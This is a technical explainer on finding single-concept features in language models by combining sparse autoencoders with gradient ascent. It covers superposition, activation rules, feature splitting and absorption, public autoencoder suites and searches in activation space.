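# Finding single-concept features in language models with sparse autoencoders and gradient ascent

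## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces any output, and few of those numbers have an obvious meaning. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they represent. One approach combines a sparse autoencoder with gradient ascent. The autoencoder, a small second network, rewrites the model's internal numbers in terms of a large set of units, many of which seem to respond to one concept each. Gradient ascent then searches for the text that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly, so that a person can read it and judge what the concept is without searching through a large body of writing.

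### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard design, the transformer, as a running sum. Each layer reads from the vector at a token's position, computes a result, and adds it back in. The running vector is called the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another. They alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which consist of many simple units called neurons and process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

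An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. The activation for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans because earlier attention layers have added information from neighbouring words.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons than that write into it. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. The individual coordinates also have no special status, because the model behaves exactly the same if you rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself.

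### Why single neurons mislead

MLP neurons look more promising, since the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. Some do match a recognisable property of the input, but many do not. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

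The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a great many more at nearly right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested for superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks on artificial data. A network with five features to store in two dimensions kept only the two most important ones when all the features were active most of the time, but it stored more when each feature was rarely active.

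Representing more features than there are dimensions works well if the features seldom occur together, but fails badly when they do. For example, if five feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if two features with a third between them are both active at strength 1, the absent middle feature reads 0.62, while the two active ones read only 0.19 each. The same subtraction then removes both active features and leaves the absent one.

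Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real models. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features.

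### The basic sparse autoencoder

If features are overlapping directions and only a few are active at a time, recovering them means finding a set of directions such that each activation is a sum of a few of them. This problem is called dictionary learning, and it has been studied since the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder solves it approximately and can handle billions of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a very simple form of the method, and other versions differ from it mostly in detail.

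Write x for one activation. The encoder computes, for every unit i in the dictionary,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The unit is a latent, and wᵢ is its encoder row. The dot product measures how far x points along that row, and bᵢ shifts the point at which the latent starts to fire. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

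x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each latent contributes its decoder direction dᵢ, scaled by how strongly it fires, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights so as to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, and the other term is the sparsity penalty.

Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct activations would not be enough to make its latents interpretable. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues used twice as many latents as the activation had dimensions, or 1,024 for the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model. That is just enough to give each coordinate one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values, which would reconstruct every activation perfectly but explain nothing. About half the latents would also be active on every token, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

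A larger λ lowers the L0, which is the average number of latents active per token, but makes the reconstruction worse. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of λ as a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Training could reduce the penalty without making anything sparser by halving every fᵢ and doubling the length of every dᵢ, so practitioners usually hold each dᵢ to length one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, which several later variants try to avoid.

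Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast the sparse autoencoder with older autoencoders that compress data through a narrow middle layer. A sparse autoencoder's middle layer can be wider than its input, but the number of units that may be active together is limited. The hope that its latents will match concepts rests on the assumption that a whole corpus touches on a vast number of concepts while any one sentence touches on few. The loss contains no term for meaning, so researchers have to check the match case by case. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes, and two more for apostrophes in particular settings, such as "I'll" and "don't". A person would probably have counted all three as one concept.

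### Gradient ascent and its origin in image models

A trained latent comes without a label. To find out what it responds to, one can treat its activation as a hill and climb it. The gradient of the activation with respect to the input lists, for each number in the input, how fast the activation would rise if that number grew slightly. Gradient ascent takes a small step along the gradient, computes it afresh, and repeats:

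input ← input + η ∇f(input)

where η is the step size. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. Training uses the same calculus the other way round: it takes the data as given and moves the weights downhill on a loss, which is gradient descent.

The idea of applying gradient ascent to a network's input dates from 2009, when Erhan and colleagues used it on image models. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made it widely known with *Inceptionism*, the Google post behind the DeepDream pictures. They started from random noise and changed the image step by step to raise a network's score for "banana". This alone worked poorly, but bananas appeared once they also required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels.

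Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the technique to the inner units of an image classifier, typically with 2,560 small steps per picture, and their name for it, feature visualization, is still used. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, followed with Lucid, a software library that let others make such pictures. The main difficulty, described in the 2017 article, is that an unconstrained search produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the neuron strongly but do not occur in real photographs. Blurring the image between steps or randomly shifting or rotating it helps, because these changes disrupt fragile patterns. But the more natural the constraints make the picture look, the harder it is to tell whether its content came from the network or from the constraints. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also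 show one neuron whose optimized images include cats, foxes and cars, and conclude that neurons may not be the right units to study.

### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent improves an input through small changes, such as making a pixel slightly redder. Prompts don't allow such changes because a token can only be kept or replaced with a different one. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens.

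A usable gradient exists for the embedding vectors, and early attempts optimized those vectors directly. However, the optimized vector generally doesn't match any token, and replacing it with the nearest real one can lose much of the activation. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) traces this finding to 2018 experiments on BERT, an early language model from Google. Letting each position hold a blend of tokens during the search also failed on BERT, though it had moderate success on smaller models. More recent methods are only loosely "gradient ascent", because they use the gradient just to shortlist token swaps and then run the model to see which swap raises the activation.

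Optimizing text can produce gibberish, much as optimizing an image can produce noise. Many methods therefore include a fluency penalty, which lowers the score of text to which the language model assigns low probability.

### Dataset search, the usual alternative

Most researchers find out what a latent responds to by dataset search, which involves no optimization. They run the model over a large body of text, record how strongly the latent fires on each token, and look for what the ten or twenty passages with the highest values share. One pass over the corpus covers every latent, whereas the compute needed for ascent grows with each latent studied. Dataset search therefore takes far less compute for a survey of thousands of latents, but Thompson and colleagues expect ascent to take much less for a handful. Dataset search also finds real text and lets researchers examine middling activations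 as well as the highest, while ascent usually produces a single extreme example.

However, scanning a dataset can only find text that the corpus contains. In Pythia-12B, a larger model from the same family as the one above, Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to "for example" and "i.e.". Their search found that the misspelling "exmaple" is a strong trigger and that the combination "i.e. for example" activates the neuron more strongly than the ordinary phrases do. Finding the misspelling in real text would take a very large scan, and their dataset analysis missed the combination.

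A narrow corpus can also mislead, because a neuron's top passages may share a pattern there that does not hold in other text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared the top sentences for one BERT neuron in several collections. In Quora questions they were about the meaning of songs, in Wikipedia passages they were historical statements that open with a date, and in novels they described people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of bags and coats. Across four corpora, the 25 annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Annotators also agreed that there was a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, about the same as for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. A clear pattern in the top passages is therefore poor evidence that a direction means anything. Autoencoder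 latents should show more consistent patterns across corpora if they are as specific as their makers hope, but the top passages from one corpus cannot establish that they do.

Patterns that always occur together cause a related problem. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) mentions a concept that happens to go with one language in the corpus. The top passages then cannot show whether the latent responds to the subject or the language, but ascent can build text that has one without the other. In *Inceptionism*, a Google team optimized images for "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training images never showed one without an arm. Photographs of dumbbells would have shown arms too, without showing whether the network's response depended on them, whereas the synthetic images suggested that it did. Ascent cannot remove a correlation that the network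 has learned, and it should not, because that correlation is part of what one wants to know.

An optimized prompt is still not conclusive evidence of what a feature represents. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples, and a prompt found by an optimizer is a selected example, just like a passage picked from a corpus.

### How the two halves fit together

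Extracting a concept from a model involves two separate steps. The first is training the autoencoder by gradient descent, which produces latents without labels, however good the autoencoder is. The second uses gradient ascent to find inputs that show what a latent detects. This search doesn't change the latents, so improving it can't fix a latent that mixes two concepts.

No single paper founded the combination. It grew out of dictionary learning on one side and, on the other, feature visualization, which later borrowed its text-search methods from research on attacking chatbots. Bricken and colleagues already listed the design of inputs that activate a given feature among the things a good decomposition should make possible. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, present their work as the first to apply this kind of search to autoencoder latents, which they consider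 more precise targets than neurons, although Cardoso and colleagues cite an application from 2024. In practice the task has these steps:

1. Train or download a sparse autoencoder for one layer of the model.
2. Pick a latent and search for text that makes it fire as strongly as possible.
3. Compare that text with the top passages from a corpus, and describe the concept in words.
4. Measure whether the latent responds to that concept and to nothing else.
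5. Add or remove the latent's direction in the model's activations, and see whether the output changes as the description predicts.

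## Choosing or training the sparse autoencoder

Researchers can often download a sparse autoencoder for an open model, and training one is also feasible for small models. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on 500 million tokens, using one GPU for each. Either way, the researcher has to choose which activations the autoencoder reads, how many latents it has, how many of them fire on a typical token, and what rule determines which ones fire. These choices affect which concepts get their own latent, and the rule also affects whether gradient ascent can start.

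### Layer and site

An autoencoder usually reads activations from one point in the model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The attention and MLP outputs contain only what that layer computes. The residual stream also carries the outputs of earlier layers, so it is the natural place to check whether the model represents a concept at all. However, when McDougall and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the prediction loss rose more for the residual stream than for the other two sites, although the share of variance lost was about the same.

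The right layer depends on the concept, because information moves between tokens as it passes up the model. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, to name the first letter of a word. Up to about layer 18, the model stored the letter at the word's position. After that, attention had copied it to the position where the model answers, and changing the activation at the word had little effect. Searching in a late layer also takes more computation, since each gradient must pass back through all the layers below.

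McDougall and colleagues offer the widest choice of dictionaries at four depths, roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. Google's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends starting with those layers unless the aim is to trace a whole circuit.

### Width and sparsity level

A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better and has room for rarer concepts, but it is also more likely to split a concept across several latents. Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents for Gemma 3.

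The L0 matters at least as much. Chanin and colleagues tested how well single latents detect the first letter of a token, using the public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Latents at low L0 were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many cases, while those at high L0 caught most cases but also fired on tokens that began with other letters. The F1 score, which combines both kinds of error into a number between 0 and 1, was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the lower half of the model and 50 to 100 in the upper half.

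Those averages combine letters with very different results. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. When the researchers instead used the latents to change which letter the model named, an L0 of 75 to 150 worked best, and dictionaries with 16,000 latents did better than those with 65,000. An L0 of 50 to 100 is a reasonable starting point, but all of this evidence comes from spelling.

### Activation rules and the gradient

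Write zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ for a latent's pre-activation, the value before any rule decides whether the latent fires. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the four common rules:

| Rule | Activation fᵢ | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | max(0, zᵢ) | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |
| TopK | zᵢ if it is among the k largest for this token, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux |
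| BatchTopK | zᵢ if it is among the n × k largest in a batch of n tokens, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux |
| JumpReLU | zᵢ if it exceeds a learned threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents) |

The last three rules avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, because they limit how many latents fire without penalising how strongly they fire. L_aux keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

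TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token. In one of Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Under this rule, whether a latent is active depends on which other tokens are in the batch, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with one fixed threshold for all latents, estimated from the smallest positive activation in each of many batches.

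JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. The number of active latents (L0) changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training uses an approximate gradient for the thresholds. Reaching a particular L0 used to take several training runs with different values of λ. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the squared difference between L0 and a target value.

BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU performed similarly. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better except at the lowest L0 tested. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure whether people found the latents easier to interpret.

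The choice of activation rule matters more for a later search. When a rule sets a latent to zero, a small change in the input usually leaves it at zero, so its gradient is also zero. The approximate gradient used to train JumpReLU does not help, because it adjusts the thresholds, which a search holds fixed. Gradient ascent on the pre-activation zᵢ avoids this problem, because the gradient of zᵢ with respect to x is always the encoder row wᵢ.

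For example, a JumpReLU latent with encoder row (0.6, 0.8), bias −0.2 and threshold 2 has a pre-activation of 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.8 at x = (1, 0.5). This is below the threshold, so the latent's activation and its gradient are both zero, and gradient ascent on the latent's activation never moves x. Gradient ascent on the pre-activation with step size 0.5 adds (0.3, 0.4) to x at each step. The pre-activation rises from 0.8 to 1.3, 1.8 and then 2.3, so the latent fires after the third step.

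With plain ReLU, the same latent would have been active from the start, since its pre-activation of 0.8 is positive. A ReLU search stalls only where the pre-activation is negative. BatchTopK, with its fixed threshold, behaves like JumpReLU.

With TopK, a latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the k largest, so raising it may not be enough. Suppose k is 1 and a second latent has encoder row (0.8, 0.6) and bias 1. Its pre-activation starts at 2.1, and the same three steps raise it to 3.54, so the target, at 2.3, still doesn't fire. The target gains only 0.02 on the second latent per step and would need more than 65 steps to overtake it, by which point x would be far larger than anything the model is likely to produce. A search on a TopK latent should therefore end with a check that the latent fires. If it doesn't, the search can instead maximise the target's pre-activation minus the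 k-th largest.

### Dead latents and split concepts

Some latents, called dead latents, never fire, and they are easy to find by counting activations over a large sample of text. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that 43 per cent of the latents in a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2 were dead at an L0 of 32, and 81 per cent at an L0 of 10. They trained on only about 14 million tokens and counted a latent as dead after five batches in which it did not fire, so a longer run would probably give lower shares.

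The usual remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss, L_aux, which trains the most promising of them, usually 512, to reconstruct the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) used this loss and ended with a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its autoencoders. Anyone using an older autoencoder should check how often a latent fires before searching for its best input. A dead latent still has an encoder row, so a search on its pre-activation will return a prompt, but that prompt is not evidence of what the latent detects in practice.

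Latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens are also a problem, since few concepts are that common. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty that removed every such latent, and they found that frequently active latents were slightly harder to interpret.

Splitting occurs when several latents divide a concept that one could have covered. In one Gemma 2 dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect splitting, they train a classifier on the single best latent, then the best two, and so on. For the letter L, the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For letters with no split, no added latent raised it by as much as 0.01.

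A split does little harm if each part has a clear meaning. But a search on the lowercase latent will return only lowercase examples, and someone who looks only at that latent could conclude that the model has no general representation of the letter.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent appears to track a concept but doesn't activate on some examples of it, because a more specific latent activates instead.

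Chanin and colleagues found a clear example in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. A general latent fires on tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". Another latent fires on variants of that word. To test whether this "short" latent also represents the first letter, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier on the model's activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's decoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. However, the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for answering "S", but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the probe direction from it.

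The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let g be the direction for the general concept and s the direction for the specific one, both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is g + s, because the word always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues consider these two latents:

w₁ = g − δs, d₁ = g

w₂ = s, d₂ = s + δg

If δ is 0, each latent represents one concept, and both fire at strength 1 on "short", for a total L1 cost of 2. For larger δ, the general latent fires at only 1 − δ on "short", and the specific latent's decoder supplies the missing δg. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the cost falls to 2 − δ. Training therefore favours δ = 1, where the general latent does not fire on "short". Fixing the decoder directions at length one raises the cost at δ = 1 to about 1.41, which is still below 2.

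Rules without an L1 penalty also encourage absorption, because it frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues saw this in a small BatchTopK autoencoder trained on artificial data. Absorption can also be partial. When they let the specific feature occur without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

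They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They defined the absorption rate as the share of the probe's correctly classified tokens on which the main latents do not activate and one other latent clearly carries the letter. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026) reproduced the measurement on autoencoders with 16,000 latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The mean rate was 3.2 per cent, and rates ranged from 12.7 per cent at an L0 of 22 to 1.0 per cent at an L0 of 445.

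These rates are probably too low, because the method ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. They may also be specific to spelling. Dvořák applied the same test to whether a token is capitalised and found no absorption in 727 candidate tokens from Gemma 2 2B or 273 from the 9B model. A newer metric gave 12 per cent for capitalisation, against 3 per cent for random directions, but it measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction without checking whether the model uses it. Capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough data to test properly, so it is still unclear how common absorption is for concepts such as deception.

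Gradient ascent on the general latent will not reveal the gap, because it finds inputs on which the latent fires strongly, and "short" is not one of them. Finding the exceptions requires a list of cases where the concept is known to be present, or a probe that can identify such cases.

### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka training, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, tries to prevent absorption by changing the loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as training several nested autoencoders at once. The first m latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves:

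x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = c + Σᵢ≤ₘ fᵢ dᵢ

The loss sums the reconstruction errors for several values of m, the largest of which covers the whole dictionary. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), this encourages general features in the early latents and more specific ones in the later latents, and it reduces absorption.

The two-latent example shows why. Suppose the general latent also has to reconstruct "short" on its own. Its error is then 1 + δ², so absorption now increases the error. Training balances δ² against the λδ reduction in the sparsity penalty, and the best value is δ = λ/2. Chanin and colleagues used a λ of 0.00003 in their toy experiments, which would leave almost no absorption. This protection works only if the general latent belongs to a group that excludes the specific one.

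Matryoshka training does not change the encoder formula, so a gradient search works as before. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. McDougall and colleagues used it for their Gemma 3 dictionaries but list whether it resolves feature splitting as an open question.

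### Taking the model's output into account

All the losses so far treat two reconstruction errors of the same size as equally bad, but the model does not respond to them equally. Olmo and colleagues found that changes of equal size to an activation could differ a thousandfold in their effect on the prediction loss, depending on direction. Their gradient-aware autoencoder is a TopK autoencoder that selects the k latents with the largest values of

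zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · ∇ₓL|

where L is the language model's prediction loss and β sets the weight of the second term. That term estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. This gradient helps decide which latents the autoencoder learns, and is separate from the later gradient ascent on the input.

On GPT-2 Small, reconstruction error was about the same as for TopK, and the reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions slightly less. The share of dead latents at an L0 of 32 fell from 43 to 34 per cent. The largest difference was in steering. Adding a latent's direction to the model's activations raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much, on average, as with TopK latents. Most of this gain came from having fewer latents with no effect, since the strongest latents in the two dictionaries had similar effects. Three human raters, who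 did not know which autoencoder a latent came from, judged the two kinds similarly interpretable.

These autoencoders are less convenient for a text search. Whether a latent fires depends on the activation and also on the prediction loss, which depends on the next token. Ascent on zᵢ still works, but confirming that the latent fires requires an extra backward pass through the model.

The scale of the autoencoder's input also matters. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies the readout, the final linear map from the model's last activation to its token scores. A readout amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, errors in the first direction count 10,000 times as heavily when an autoencoder is trained on the scores. Xiao and Wilson remove this weighting by decomposing the readout matrix as UΣVᵀ,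 where Σ contains the amplification factors, and training on UVᵀ(h − μ), where h is the last activation and μ is its mean. This loses no information, because each form can be converted into the other.

In artificial data with known features, removing a 100-to-1 difference in scale raised the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. The features in that data were sparse before the readout scaled them. When the features were instead sparse in the scores themselves, training on the scores gave a similarity of 0.836, and removing the scale lowered it to 0.482. In a separate experiment, correcting the weights in the loss while leaving the input scaled gave less than half of the benefit.

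The practical gain for language models looks small. Removing the scale reconstructed the underlying activation better than training on the scores did in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sparsity level, but it reconstructed the scores themselves worse in 17. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the last activation did almost as well, with a share of variance explained at most 0.0124 lower. The individual input coordinates also detected text labels better than the learned latents in all 18 settings. Someone using a residual-stream autoencoder can therefore keep it, but someone training on token scores should test both scalings.

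### Public dictionaries

Google's two Gemma Scope releases offer the widest range of layers and widths. AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of the original model card, lists the dictionaries for Gemma 2. Llama Scope, released in 2024, covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Suite | Models | Layers | Widths | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16k and 65k (2B), 16k and 131k (9B), 131k (27B); up to 1 million in selected layers | JumpReLU |
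| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All, with more choice in four | 16k and 256k; also 64k and 1 million in the four layers | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, target L0 from 10 to 150 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32k and 128k | TopK |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 32k to 128k | TopK, k of 50 or 100 |

The sparse autoencoder should match the version of the model under study, base or chat. Gemma Scope 2 has separate autoencoders for the two versions of each model. McDougall and colleagues made the chat ones by continuing to train the base ones on the model's replies to users. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, and the exception is Qwen3.5-27B.

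Smaller releases cover some other recent models. *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies a 2026 conference paper on steering refusals, has 20,480 latents for each of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B-Base. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* has JumpReLU dictionaries of 49,152 latents for Gemma 4 E2B, with layers released as they finish training. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B with 40,960 latents each. Each autoencoder in the suite was trained on only 110 million tokens, all from text about coding, so it is a poor choice for concepts that rarely come up in code.

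## Gradient ascent on the activations themselves

The simplest gradient search changes the activation vector, not the text. This avoids the problem that tokens cannot change by small amounts, and it needs only the autoencoder's weights, but it finds nothing new for a single latent.

### Climbing one latent

While a ReLU latent is active, its gradient is its encoder row w, so every step of ascent adds the same vector. After t steps of size η from an activation x₀,

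xₜ = x₀ + tηw

f(xₜ) = f(x₀) + tη‖w‖²

The latent's value rises by η‖w‖² per step and never levels off. There is no best activation, only longer and longer ones.

Fixing the length of x at r gives the search an end point. The dot product w · x equals r‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when θ is zero. The search therefore stops at x = r w/‖w‖, the encoder row rescaled to length r. The search is unnecessary because that row is already in the weight matrix, and the row's several hundred or several thousand numbers do not explain what the latent means.

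The vector that gradient ascent finds can also differ from the latent's decoder direction. In the absorption example, the general latent for words starting with S had encoder row g − δs but decoder direction g. Ascent on that latent would return a vector that points partly away from "short", although the latent's contribution to the reconstruction does not.

### Penalising the other latents

The search becomes more informative if it also has to keep other latents quiet. For a target latent j, the objective is

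J(x) = fⱼ(x) − μ Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢ(x), with ‖x‖ = r

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is now wⱼ minus μ times the sum of the encoder rows of all other active latents. It changes whenever one of them switches on or off, so the solution depends on the target's neighbours as well as its own row.

In a two-dimensional example, three latents have encoder rows (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and each has a bias of −0.2. The target is latent 1, and x has length 1.

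| Search | x | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| μ = 0.2 | (0.984, −0.179) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent 2 must be silent | (0.904, −0.428) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Plain ascent returns latent 1's encoder row, where latent 2 activates half as strongly as latent 1. Latent 2's activation reaches zero where 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0.2. Substituting this into x₁² + x₂² = 1 gives x₁² − 0.24x₁ − 0.6 = 0, whose positive solution is x₁ ≈ 0.904. Any μ above about 0.44 leads to this point. Isolating latent 1 reduces its activation by about 12 per cent.

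Sometimes no vector of length 1 activates the target latent alone. Adding a fourth latent with encoder row (0.6, −0.8) and the same bias gives latent 1 a neighbour on each side. Both neighbours are inactive only if x₁ is at most 1/3, and no vector of length 1 keeps them both inactive while activating latent 1. The best the search can do is shrink the vector to (1/3, 0), where latent 1 fires alone but only at 0.13. Real dictionaries are likely to have this kind of crowding, because they may have tens of thousands of latents in a space of about two thousand dimensions. A moderate penalty on the other latents is then more sensible than requiring them all to be inactive.

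Even a successful search of this kind describes only the autoencoder. The language model takes no part in it.

### Feature gradients

Linus Lee's 2024 feature gradients technique uses a similar objective to edit sentences. Lee worked with a text embedding model, which represents a whole sentence as one vector, and a decoder that turns such vectors back into text. Lee trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of about 31 million sentences and had GPT-4 label the latents.

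The obvious way to make a sentence more nautical is to add the decoder direction of a nautical latent to its embedding. But that direction overlaps with others, so a strong edit also changes things that should have stayed the same. Another option is to encode the embedding, change one latent's value, decode the result and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Feature gradients go further:

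1. Add the latent's direction to the embedding, as a starting point.
2. Choose a target value tᵢ for every latent, so that the chosen latent changes and the others keep their values.
3. Adjust the embedding by gradient descent to reduce the average of (fᵢ(x) − tᵢ)² over all latents.

Lee's code runs this for 500 steps. The penalty holds the other latents at their values in the original sentence, whereas the single-latent search pushes them to zero. The original values are easier to match because a real sentence produced them.

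In Lee's main example, the original passage ends with software that makes people "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers". Plain addition replaced this with sailors and engineers who build vessels and "navigate faster and more dreamily". Feature gradients produced a crew who become "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers". This version is just as nautical and much closer to the original wording.

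Lee selected the examples by hand and did no systematic comparison. After hundreds of edits, Lee had the impression that feature gradients worked best for precise changes, such as adding a particular word or number, and plain addition worked better for broad ones, such as changing topic or tone. Lee suggests this is because a change of topic should bring related features along with it.

### Gradient steering in the sparse code

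A search can also change the latent values directly and then decode them. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) did this in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* to change the style of feedback on students' C++ code. The styles were the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of cognitive complexity used in education: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 3,000 examples.

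They first fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on half of this data, then trained autoencoders on the queries in layer 15. A query is the vector an attention head uses to select which other tokens to draw information from. Each head had its own autoencoder, which expanded a query of 96 numbers into 512 latents.

For each style k, the prototype cₖ is the average code of the examples in that style. The method converts distances to the prototypes into probabilities:

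p(k | z) = exp(−‖z − cₖ‖) / Σₘ exp(−‖z − cₘ‖)

Here z is the code of the current text. To steer towards a target style t, the search repeats

z ← z + η ∇ log p(t | z)

with η = 0.8, until the gradient is small. The decoder then turns z into a new query and the model continues from there. Writing uₖ for the unit vector that points from cₖ to z, the gradient is

∇ log p(t | z) = −uₜ + Σₖ p(k | z) uₖ

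Each step therefore moves the code towards the target prototype and away from the others, especially those it currently resembles. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas found that jumping straight to the target prototype, where the target style is most probable, made the outputs less varied. A gradual search can stop before reaching the prototype, because the gradient shrinks as the target style becomes clearly the most probable.

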